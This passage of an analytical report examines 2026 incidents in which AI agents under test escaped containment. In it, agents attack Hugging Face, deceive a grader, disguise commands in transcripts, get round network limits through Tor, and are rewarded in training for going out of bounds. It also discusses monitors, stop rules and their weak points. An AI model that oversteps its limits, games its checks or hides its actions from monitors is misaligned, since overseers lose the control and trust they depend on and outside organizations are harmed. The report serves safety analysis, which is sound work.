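An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group by its odds in another. If, for example, 2 percent of the drugs approved at other times were eventually withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 percent of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very uncertain, and the confidence interval would allow anything from 2.6 to 36 percent.

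FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data but stood by the main finding, so the direction of the original results is more reliable than their size. In a larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Their evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

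Difficult drugs probably account for some of the difference. They take longest to review, so they would pile up before the deadline and cause more trouble later whatever the FDA did. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, and difficult drugs should be common there too.

The study makes it more plausible that AI testers under a deadline would check less well, but it provides little evidence about containment. A hurried drug reviewer may miss a danger in the product, whereas in the AI lapses the test itself did the damage. The FDA also had fixed dates, many comparable decisions and a public record of what happened afterwards. A similar study of AI labs would compare tests in the last days before a release with tests at other times, and count how often each group ran with an open network or no monitoring. The labs may have that data but have not published it.

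### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

The main evidence here is OpenAI's estimate that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The agents' behavior supports this estimate. They planned their deceptions openly in their written reasoning, where a monitor could read the plans. They sometimes tried to erase or tamper with records of their actions, but OpenAI found no attempt that had altered the logs its monitors see. OpenAI also has a model that reviews risky commands in its coding product before they run. In early experiments, this safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried it on.

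However, after a monitor pages staff, they still have to decide whether to stop the test. On June 27 responders had an alert, understood much of what the agents were doing, and let the run continue. If a monitor catches 90 percent of attacks but staff stop the test in only half of those cases, they prevent 45 percent of attacks. OpenAI's new rule on pausing tests after a severe alert may therefore matter as much as the monitor.

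Instructions to stay within bounds would have helped less across many runs than their effect on a single run suggests. OpenAI measured a roughly hundredfold reduction in attacks from such instructions. If a model would otherwise attack something in 5 percent of runs, that reduction would lower the rate to 0.05 percent, or about five attacks in 10,000 runs. A lab that tests on this scale also needs a barrier that holds when a model doesn't follow its instructions.

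The other lapses are simpler. A closed network at Irregular and tighter internet controls at AISI would probably have kept the models away from real organizations, so ordinary safeguards would likely have prevented most of the harm. But the missing safeguards explain only how the harm became possible. Production pressure is one of several possible explanations for why they were missing.

### Capability that outran expectations

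OpenAI presents the attack mainly as a surprise. It describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization. Its network controls worked against the threat they were built for, denying an agent access to the internet on July 9. The agent then got around them through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. Another week of preparation might well have left the flaw undiscovered. On this view, a patient and well-funded lab would have suffered the same attack.

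Cal Newport, a computer scientist, rejects this account. He argues that the systems in such a test are designed to get around internet restrictions and hack into servers. A tester who checks whether a model can break into computers has to prepare for the possibility that it can. OpenAI also had a written policy for very dangerous models. According to Fortune (2026), AI safety experts thought the July models might have reached a risk category for which the policy was supposed to require a pause in development.

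Surprise is a good explanation for the unknown flaw, but it doesn't explain the lack of monitoring well, because monitoring is meant to catch failures that nobody has foreseen. It explains the lack of monitoring after May even less well, because by then one team had already watched agents reach the internet.

### Ordinary weak security

OpenAI's security may simply not have been very good. Newport calls the real problem sloppiness. Jake Williams, a security practitioner quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI's security team knew its agents were exploiting the package service and still did not add the monitoring needed to detect further attacks.

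The Times report strengthens this explanation because it describes weaknesses unrelated to tests. Independent researchers found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed its computer code and users' chats. They said the company at first disregarded their reports. If security was weak throughout the company, that would explain why it was weak in the test environment, whether or not the test was hurried.

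But production pressure may have caused the weak security. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI's security looked like that of a lab that had grown quickly over four years and cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its infrastructure. If Saxe is right, the weaknesses built up over several years of production pressure, and no single deadline created them. Allowing two more weeks for a test would not have replaced a credential that many workloads shared, but hiring more security engineers might have.

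### Training that rewarded probing

The models themselves may be the main cause. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that models had earned rewards for going out of bounds. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, through an interface that couldn't set the time. It took control of its machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. This kind of probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

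A lab could therefore build a reasonable sandbox without rushing and still lose control of its models, because it had unintentionally trained them to look for ways out. Differences in such training also explain why two equally capable models can behave differently in the same environment, which production pressure cannot.

Training explains why the agents attacked, but not why the network failed to stop them. It also does not rule out production pressure, since people decide how to train a model. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that the scale of training, unstable infrastructure and subtle misconfigurations make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Running the tasks anyway trades thoroughness for efficiency, although OpenAI does not say what role its schedule played. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its approach to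 safety, blames careless training as well as poor security, according to 杨.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a reason to doubt that managers' choices matter so much. *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, argues that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event follows another quickly and with little slack. Small faults then combine before anyone can intervene. An extra safety device may not help, because it adds parts that can interact with everything else.

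OpenAI's package mirror fits this description well, since the agents used a safeguard both to get out and to exchange messages. Jeff Brown, another practitioner quoted by IANS, notes that in the last stage the agents went from one compromised machine at Hugging Face to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

The earlier stages were slow. About six weeks passed between the first observation of forbidden internet access and the restart of the cyber tests, and people could have intervened on any day in between, so the system was loosely coupled and the response was poor. The lapses at Irregular were also hardly complex, since the models used a connection that was already open. Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is easy to find both after an accident.

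Perrow did not intend the theory as an excuse for managers. In later writing he denied that Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Challenger* were normal accidents, and attributed them to leaders who had not tried very hard. He also took a plant's design largely as given, but a lab chooses how to build its test environment. Many workloads shared one mirror and one credential, which is convenient and takes little effort. Pressure to save effort could therefore have helped create the complexity that Perrow's theory treats as the cause.

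Robinson wants AI labs to operate like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The theory does raise a difficulty for this proposal, because Perrow's main example of a system that careful management could not make safe was a nuclear plant.

### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. They also tend to judge a decision more harshly when it ended badly. In a 1991 study, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anesthesiologists to assess the care in 21 cases in which a patient was injured. Each case had two versions that described the same treatment, one with a temporary injury and one with a permanent injury. When the researchers changed the injury from temporary to permanent, the share of reviewers who rated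 the care as appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

Readers of the reports on OpenAI are in a similar position. If the attack on Hugging Face had failed, the same tests with the same missing monitors might look like a sensible compromise. This bias is especially likely to affect the judgment that haste caused the attack, because almost any decision at a technology company can be described as hurried.

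The e-mails are less affected by this problem because they were written before anything had gone wrong. But journalists looked for warnings after the attack, so they would naturally find the ones that came true. A large company whose staff raise hundreds of concerns a year will probably have one on file to match any accident. To correct for this, an investigator would have to collect all the warnings about testing from the same months, including those that led to action and those that came to nothing. The e-mails are typical of how the company worked if executives usually answered such warnings by citing the schedule, and an unlucky exception if they usually acted on them.

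### An institute with no product to sell

Commercial competition is hardest to blame in the case of AISI, whose agents attacked strangers during its July runs even though it earns nothing from the models it tests. On July 25, the day the runs began, Fortune was already describing GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the seven models tested, as newly released, so that model's launch cannot have depended on the runs.

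Defenders of the pressure argument can point out that government institutes have deadlines too. AISI's results lose value as soon as a stronger model appears, and the institute had itself warned of pressure to move quickly. But if any shortage of time counts as production pressure, every organization is always under it, and such pressure no longer distinguishes a racing company from a careful one.

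Commercial pressure could have caused OpenAI's lapse even though AISI had one without it, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though some patients have never smoked. But AISI's case shows that a lapse is weak evidence of commercial pressure, because similar lapses happen without it.

It also gives a documented example of an alternative explanation, in which the institute did not update its judgment about risk as models improved. OpenAI could have made the same mistake for reasons unrelated to its race against its rivals.

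### The weakest step

The evidence for the four steps varies between organizations, and it is thin in the same place each time.

| Step | OpenAI | Tests run by Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organization was under pressure | Strong evidence | Strong for the labs; Irregular's chief executive cited time pressures | Some, but not commercial |
| The pressure reached its tests | Reported by two employees | Likely, with two or three days for thousands of simulations | No direct evidence |
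| A safeguard was missing because of it | Possible, but undocumented | Doubtful, since the check takes seconds | No evidence; open access was standard |
| The safeguard would have prevented the harm | Likely | Almost certain | Likely |

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that safeguards were missing because of production pressure. OpenAI was under pressure and safeguards were missing, but the only public evidence that one led to the other is a single exchange of e-mails. Weak engineering and an outdated view of the risk explain the gaps about as well.

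Production pressure may still have played a part. The rival explanations account well for why OpenAI's environment had weaknesses in the first place, but less well for why known weaknesses stayed open after the first warnings. A wish to keep experiments running would naturally explain the quick restart on July 7, although overconfidence in the repair would explain it too.

The two employees' full e-mails might show whether production pressure contributed to the lapses. If the employees asked for the kind of monitoring that OpenAI has since extended to its research, and executives put it off to keep a release date, then pressure helped cause at least one of the gaps. If they asked for something else, such as better protection against theft of the models, the e-mails would still be evidence of OpenAI's priorities but would do little to explain why its agents got out.

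## Warning signs inside the organization

The two OpenAI employees warned of missing monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face, so at least some people saw part of the danger in time. The British sociologist Barry Turner studied why such knowledge often fails to prevent an accident. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which draws on official inquiries into British accidents, he argued that most disasters have an incubation period. Events that contradict an organization's beliefs about its hazards pile up, and people overlook or misread them until the period ends with something nobody can misread.

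One of Turner's cases was the Welsh village of Aberfan, where a heap of mining waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966 and killed 144 people. Heaps in the area had slid before, and local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger. In this and other inquiries, Turner found that the relevant facts were scattered among people who did not compare them, and that experts discounted complaints from outsiders. Staff also concentrated on a "decoy", a well-defined problem they could solve, and believed they had dealt with the danger. OpenAI's repair of July 5 and 6 looks like a response to a decoy. The flaw in the package mirror was real, but fixing it did not stop the agents from working together.

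At OpenAI, 82 days passed between the first file an agent is known to have left on the mirror and the first break-in at Hugging Face. Events during this incubation period can serve as warnings if people are able to recognize them. The length of the period can't, because people can identify when it began only after the disaster.

### Near misses that feel like successes

A near miss should be the easiest of these events to learn from, because it reveals a danger without the damage. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people do learn from near misses. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. One group was students, and the other was employees and contractors of NASA, which had lost two shuttles after years of damage that looked harmless. Both groups rated the manager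 with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and rated the manager who failed significantly differently.

In a second set of experiments, participants who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than those who did not. They felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds. Lab staff who have been taught to calculate risks correctly could therefore still be too relaxed after a near miss.

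An example shows how far this feeling can depart from the evidence. Suppose a team thinks a barrier is equally likely to be strong, failing in 1 percent of tests, or weak, failing in 10 percent. Its best estimate of the failure rate is the average, 5.5 percent. If the barrier holds in the next test, the estimate should fall to 5.3 percent. If the barrier fails and only luck prevents harm, the estimate should rise to 9.2 percent, because a weak barrier is ten times as likely to fail as a strong one. A team that counts that failure as a success lowers its estimate when it should raise it.

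Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that whether people become complacent after a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Those who saw it as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

AISI could have described the near miss it published on July 21 as well-built infrastructure stopping a model, or as a model with an impossible task trying to attack its own testers over the open internet. The first description suggests strengthening the infrastructure further, which AISI did, while the second draws attention to the faulty task and the open connection. However, the experiments used short scenarios, and nobody has repeated them with staff at AI labs.

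### Signs that an outsider could count

After an accident, almost anything can look like a warning. A warning sign is more useful if it is defined so that someone with access to the records, but no stake in the outcome, can count it before anything goes wrong. The incidents of 2026 suggest several such signs.

| Sign | What to count | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| One anomaly closed as several local faults | Incident records that involve the same system but have no joint investigation | OpenAI's package mirror, June 27 and July 5 |
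| Quick restart | Days from the discovery of an incident to the next test of the same kind | OpenAI, two days in July |
| Exception turned default | Tests that use a special permission without a written reason of their own | AISI's open internet access |
| Outdated risk judgment | New models tested since the last written review of the environment | AISI's judgment about that access |
| Borrowed alarms | Share of alerts from monitoring that nobody built for the test | OpenAI and AISI, four alerts out of four |
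| Outsiders first | Time between an outsider's reaction and the organization's own discovery | Hugging Face's announcement, four days before OpenAI made the connection |
| Warnings answered with a date | Written concerns whose reply cites the schedule and leaves the safeguard as it was | The e-mails of two OpenAI employees |

Repeated anomalies are hard to spot in a list of incidents because each entry can describe a different fault. At OpenAI, staff saw forbidden internet access in May, a scan of the network on June 27, an overloaded server on July 5 and odd use of credentials on July 19. All four involved the package mirror, but they look unrelated when sorted by type of fault instead of by system. OpenAI has not published how the team that saw the May activity recorded it, so it is unclear how many times staff closed the matter.

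The time before a restart means little without knowing what remained unexplained. AISI took about nine weeks to resume most of its testing, while OpenAI took two days after the takeover of the mirror. OpenAI's restart looked hasty because many questions were still open. Irregular corrected its network settings within a day, which was the right speed for a known open connection. An investigator could count the open questions as well as the days, for instance by checking whether the record explains how the intruder got in, what it was trying to do and whether it had help.

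An exception can become a default without anyone approving the change. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests, so each new test inherited the permission from the last one. If every test had needed a written reason for internet access, the records would have shown how many had none. OpenAI's shared credential for the mirror could be a similar case, although the company describes it as part of the design rather than an exception.

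A risk judgment that predates the newest model is a weak warning sign, because every organization has some. The number of models tested since the last review is more informative, because capability changes with new models rather than with time. A six-month-old review may be current at an institute that has tested nothing new since, and badly out of date at a lab that has tested five models.

Side effects triggered the alarms that did go off. None came from a monitor configured with the limits of the test. At AISI, an agent invented identities and pressured a real person without setting off any alert. The institute's security monitoring detected only the agent's traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The agent had turned to Tor just to get around restrictions at GitHub, so it might have continued for longer if GitHub had been less strict.

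Outsiders also reacted before the testers did. According to Anthropic, the public registry's automatic defenses removed a harmful package about an hour after a Claude model uploaded it. Anthropic connected the upload with its own test only during its review in July. A maintainer had probably challenged AISI's agent before the institute's alert, since the agent had time to disguise its earlier activity in response.

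*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three advocates for whistleblowers, accuses OpenAI of a pattern of this kind. It lists later reports of OpenAI agents interfering with a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites, and says that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Delaying the announcement of a known incident is a different problem from failing to notice one. To use this warning sign, an investigator would need to know both when the company learned of the incident and when it announced it.

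### Tasks that no model had solved

The evidence on broken test tasks is unusually detailed, and much of it existed before the attack. Each task in ExploitGym gives the model a program and a specific real vulnerability that it is supposed to exploit. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by an analyst who had examined the benchmark earlier, counts 869 tasks. OpenAI counts 898, perhaps because it used a different version.

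The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved were only 22 percent of the total, but they made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. From these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some tasks without a known solution may be impossible rather than very hard. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a review by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, reports that the benchmark's creators believe about 30 to 40 percent of the targets are impossible to break through the intended vulnerability. The review also traces how such a task led to the message board. An agent that could not find the intended way in looked for other versions of the software or for instructions online.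 That search took it to the package mirror, where it found traces of other agents with the same difficulty.

The attack arose from a misunderstanding about grading. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the flag. In much of the attack on Hugging Face, they were trying to learn more about the grader so that they could deceive it. OpenAI later explained that its version of the grader did not check the method.

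The missing check may also have hidden how many tasks were broken. If 30 to 40 percent of the 898 tasks are impossible, about 270 to 360 are, well above the 198 without a correct answer. Models would then have passed OpenAI's grader on at least 70 impossible tasks without actually solving them. This is only a possibility, because the creators' estimate is rough and the versions of the benchmark may differ. Still, any lab could compare the number of tasks its models pass with the number experts think are solvable. If the models pass more, either the experts are wrong or the models are cheating.

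OpenAI had the record of failed attempts before July, but testers normally take an unsolved benchmark task as a limit of the model, not a fault in the test. The number of failures that should change their minds depends on how hard the task might be. If a model would solve a task in 5 percent of attempts, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 60 percent, but the chance that sixty all fail is only 5 percent. After sixty failures, someone should try to solve the task by the intended route. The agents' reasoning offers a quicker clue, since many of them wrote that they were confident their task was impossible.

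Other organizations had the same problem on a smaller scale. An error in AISI's prompt made the task look unsolvable in some runs. In two of the incidents in Irregular's environments, Claude could not reach its intended target or had difficulty doing so. In the January 2026 incident, according to Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A request to stop is a very clear sign that a task is broken, but the environment gave the model no way to make one.

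Anthropic afterwards built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted limits. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30 percent. These rates show how badly models can behave when a task has no permitted solution, but working out how much of that behavior the broken task caused would require the rates for the same exercise with a permitted solution.

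Even at OpenAI, most agents with an unsolved task probably stayed off the message board. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the board. If there were at least 20,000 agents and OpenAI spread them evenly over the tasks, some 4,400 had an unsolved one, and about three-quarters of those did not join. A broken task is therefore a poor predictor of what one agent will do, but a much better predictor that a lab running thousands of agents at once will have problems to clean up.

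### When nobody reports anything

Until July 23, Anthropic had no reports of Claude models attacking real systems from a test environment. By then there had been seven such runs, and the two organizations it was able to reach at first hadn't noticed either. People at a distance from the work can't tell whether an absence of reports means that nothing happened, that nobody looked, or that someone looked and kept quiet.

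Records can also omit events. The agents at OpenAI developed a way to display one command in their transcripts while running another. Wijk and colleagues found clear traces of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined. All the cases they found were small and obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI stated that such attempts left its monitors' logs intact, which is hard to reconcile fully with the reviewers' description of altered output in the transcripts the company gave them. The agents had to prepare the deception with commands that remained visible, so a monitor looking for the preparation could have detected it.

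A lab could measure how often staff stay silent about faults by planting harmless ones in its test environments, such as an open connection to a dummy website, and counting how many of them staff report. If staff report three out of ten, and real faults are about as easy to notice, then six genuine reports in the same period suggest about twenty genuine faults. A drop in the share of planted faults reported would be a warning even if the number of genuine reports stayed the same.

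The count would not explain why staff aren't reporting faults. They may be too busy, may not recognize a fault, or may expect trouble if they speak up. A dispute at OpenAI in the fall of 2026 was about the last reason.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) cites an October 1 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the review of the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang, a program manager, had co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

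The three gave separate accounts of what OpenAI told them. Korbak said the company cited the way he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much with outside safety organizations, and he denied having shared its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's e-mail. She said she had once needed access to that inbox for her work and had asked the IT department to remove that access, without success.

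OpenAI said all three employees had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Huo also quotes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In the memo, the leader strongly agreed with the three employees' recommendations, which included continued work with outside researchers. OpenAI has not described the violations publicly, and METR declined to comment.

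Without those details, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss someone and legal reasons not to publish them, or it may be using a vague rule against people it finds inconvenient. Koch and the two co-writers take the second view and point out that the dismissals came two days after the White House announced an accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside evaluators.

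The effect of the firings on remaining staff may depend more on what they believed than on what actually happened. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues say that the firings and the way OpenAI talked about them have left former coworkers afraid to speak. They argue that if conduct that was normal one month leads to dismissal the next, everyone has to guess what is allowed. That could happen even if OpenAI's charges were entirely correct, as long as staff did not know what the charges were.

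The letter is weak evidence that people fell silent, since its writers had left the company and were in a dispute with it. It also describes a more open culture before October. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a public petition to slow down development of the most advanced AI, which few people would do if they were afraid to disagree with their company. The dismissals therefore cannot explain why the observation of late May failed to reach the leaders who handled the July outage, but they could affect whether the next such observation reaches leaders. OpenAI could check whether the dismissals discouraged staff from speaking up by comparing how many concerns staff raised in the months before and after October, especially signed ones.

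### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that the staff do speak up and the monitors work. Someone still has to decide whether an alarm justifies stopping a test, and the arithmetic is discouraging. Imagine 1,000 unusual events in a month, of which 2 are real containment lapses. A detector catches 90 percent of the real ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 998. On average, it raises 1.8 correct alarms and 49.9 false ones, so the chance that a given alarm is real is

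1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 49.9) ≈ 3.5%

Even if a detector catches nine out of ten lapses, most of its alarms can be false, because harmless events are so common that the small share that trigger it far outnumber the real lapses. About half the time, the first twenty alarms would all be false. The person on call learns from experience to expect this, and after spending half an hour on each one, will not rush to investigate the twenty-first.

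An alarm with a 3.5 percent chance of being real still justifies a halt if the harm it would prevent is more than about 29 times as bad as the halt itself. An attack on another company could easily be that much worse than losing an afternoon of computing. But a rule to stop for every alarm would mean 52 halts a month, and a lab under pressure would not keep it for long.

A second, independent check changes the odds. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and is run only on the events the first flagged.

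| | Real lapses flagged | Harmless events flagged | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% |
| Both detectors | 1.6 | 2.5 | 39% |

Staff would now face about four alarms a month, and a halt would be worthwhile if the lapse did only two and a half times as much harm as the halt. But the two detectors together miss 19 percent of real lapses instead of 10 percent, and the gain disappears if both make the same mistakes. Two monitors that read the same reasoning could both be misled by a model's repeated claim that it is in a simulation, so checking the network traffic would be a better second test.

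Hacking tests make the problem worse, because a general security tool cannot distinguish an assigned target from a forbidden one. A monitor built for the test can do so if someone has given it a list of the permitted machines. If that cut false alarms in the example from 5 percent of harmless events to 0.1 percent, about 64 percent of alarms would be real, even without a second check.

False alarms may help explain why OpenAI's on-call staff were calm when the network scan set off an alert on June 27. They do not explain the decision to let the run continue, because by then the responders had investigated the alert, and this second check had confirmed it. The team that watched an agent reach the internet in May also had no statistical reason to doubt what it saw.

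### Which signs came before every lapse

Three of the cases have enough public detail for a comparison.

| Sign | OpenAI | Anthropic's tests at Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks without a workable solution | Yes | In some runs | In some runs |
| No live monitor built for the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outdated risk judgment | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Outsiders reacted first | Yes | In one incident | Probably |
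| Exception turned default | Possibly | Unclear | Yes |
| Same anomaly closed more than once | Yes | None known | Possibly |
| Restart within days of an incident | Yes | None known | Not published |
| Warning answered with a date | Yes, as The New York Times reported | None known | None known |

Only two signs clearly appear in all three cases. Some of the tasks had no workable solution, and nobody had built a way to monitor the tests as they ran. Both are technical facts that an outsider with the right access could establish in an afternoon. The signs that best fit theories of organizational decline, such as a repeated anomaly or a warning that managers answered by citing the schedule, are clearly documented only at OpenAI.

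A sign that comes before every lapse is a useful warning only if it is much less common in uneventful periods. If 95 percent of uneventful test periods also lacked live monitoring, its absence would barely help predict the next lapse, though building the monitor would still be a good idea. If only 20 percent lacked it, its absence would be a serious warning. Nobody has published such figures for any of the signs, and Axios and other outlets naturally looked for missed warnings at companies that had just had an incident.

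The comparison also favors organizations that disclose little. OpenAI has the most entries in the table partly because it published a detailed timeline and reporters obtained its employees' messages. Meta, which has attributed its incident to a supplier's mistake and explained little else, would have hardly any.

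## Structures inside a lab that hold when speed is rewarded

A warning sign is useful only if someone acts on it, and acting usually delays a test. Some safeguards work every day without anyone having to choose safety over speed. Others depend on a responder willing to stop a test, an official who can refuse a manager, or habits the whole organization has to keep up. After the lapses of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI announced various remedies, and production pressure could weaken any of them.

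### Limits that work without a decision

The simplest remedy is to block internet access by default. AISI's cyber tests used to have open internet access unless an engineer restricted it. AISI now expects staff to justify that access, so a test stays closed if an engineer does nothing. OpenAI uses technical controls to stop its riskiest workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through other services. Those workloads can get web content only from a controlled cache. Other research can fetch live pages through the caching service, but only with case-by-case approval.

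Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out similar rules, which the company follows and has asked outside testers to adopt. By default, a cyber test should have no outside connection except to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation.

With a closed default, haste does less harm, because a rushed engineer will probably leave the setting alone. The weak point is exceptions, which accumulate if they don't expire. A lab that grants four a month will have 48 open after a year, but only about 12 open at any time if each lapses after three months. An expiry date helps only if reviewers take renewal seriously. If they renew 95 percent of exceptions every quarter, 81 percent are still open after a year. Neither OpenAI's plan nor Anthropic's rules mentions an expiry date.

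Anthropic also wants outside testers to check the environment before they use it. The model under test should try to escape the sandbox while people watch. It should have no internet access and be told to stop and report if it succeeds. Testers should also confirm that the exercise is solvable. However, the rules do not require software that blocks a test when a check fails, so a tester with two days to deliver results could still skip the checks.

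Software that refuses to start a test would remove that temptation but create a new one, to bypass the software. If it wrongly stopped 2 percent of tests, it would interrupt a batch of 500 ten times, and someone would soon add a way around it. If each bypass required a name and a reason to be recorded, the lab could at least see how often people used it.

Anthropic has also changed how it words its prompts. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone gets the network setting wrong, but the statement becomes false and may lead a model to believe that the real systems it finds are simulated.

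An environment that is closed by default can still have gaps. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes a lapse at OpenAI on September 20, weeks after the company announced its new controls. A research model in a training sandbox had to identify the author of a blog post. The controls blocked its direct attempts to reach search engines, but it used a basic network service that was still available to get a public chatbot to answer a test question. It then sent 18 more questions, four of which asked how to use the web or find another way out. The lapse didn't require anyone to make a bad decision that day, because a supporting service had stayed within the model's reach, as the package mirror had in July.

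In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described environments that work offline. The company had also used its strongest models to attack its containment. Their findings concerned escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. Such an attack is better evidence than a month without incidents, since perhaps no model tried to get out that month. But it cannot show that the attackers found every gap, and a more capable model may find ones they missed.

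### Stop authority in practice

Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, the on-call staff who let the June 27 run continue would have been expected to pause it unless they could show that the alert was a false positive.

The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a false positive. A responder could dismiss an alert because scanning a network is a normal part of a hacking test, and still comply with the rule. Anthropic has documented a similar problem in its training. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A lab could also have someone from another team review a sample of dismissed alerts later, when doing so won't delay a test.

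The rule covers only the most severe alerts, and in August OpenAI was still working out its severity levels. A team that found the halts too disruptive could therefore reduce their number without breaking the rule by raising the threshold for a severe alert.

Pausing a test can also take up to an hour, because OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and then gives them another 30 minutes to assess it. At Hugging Face, the agents took almost 13 hours to spread from one machine to several clusters, so a halt after an hour would have prevented most of the spread. But 15 systems ran Claude's harmful package in the hour or so that it was online.

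When an attack moves that fast, software has to stop it. Anthropic has built a classifier that monitors tests for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the run and alerts a person. Stopping one run is easier to justify to impatient colleagues than stopping a whole evaluation. If the classifier wrongly ends 1 percent of 1,000 runs, staff have to repeat ten runs. Pausing the whole evaluation for half an hour after each false alarm would delay it by five hours.

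OpenAI is developing software that ends a test if the people it pages do not respond quickly, and the company eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. According to its August report, the automation is unfinished and people still pause the work themselves, although CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that unresolved problems would pause it automatically.

Railways have long used a similar device, which brakes the train if the driver releases a pedal. But it detects only pressure on the pedal, not alertness. In 2003 a train crashed near Waterfall, Australia, killing seven people, after the driver apparently had a heart attack and the weight of the driver's legs held the pedal down. Similarly, a responder could defeat an automatic halt by acknowledging every page just to stop the timer.

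A stop rule also fails if the monitor misses the problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A lab could keep its 30-minute rule while its monitors miss more of the problems that should trigger it. OpenAI's new system relies partly on signals other than the model's written reasoning. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators with more computing power. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when a model touches them, and programs that regularly test whether its controls work, which could reveal that a monitor has stopped working.

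### Who can waive the remedies

The table compares the main remedies that the three organizations have announced since July.

| Organization | What changed | Enforced by | Who can waive it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No internet for the riskiest workloads | Machine | Unclear | Mixed; a model in training reached a chatbot in September |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of models' reasoning in training and tests that use tools | Machine | Unclear | OpenAI's estimate that it would have given over a day's warning in July |
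| OpenAI | Pause after a severe alert | People; automatic stop planned | The paged teams, by finding a false positive | None known |
| Anthropic | Classifier that blocks escape attempts and ends the run | Machine | Unclear | None known |
| Anthropic | No internet by default, and a check before each evaluation | People, including outside testers | Anthropic and the tester together | None known |
| AISI | Internet access only with a justification | People decide; network controls enforce | Unclear | None known |
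| AISI | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions | Machine | Unclear | None known |

Machines enforce most of these limits, but people decide when to relax them. The three organizations have said little about who those people are. AISI's October progress report mentions work on how the institute makes decisions about risk during tests. By then, AISI had completed only the first phase of its improvements, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

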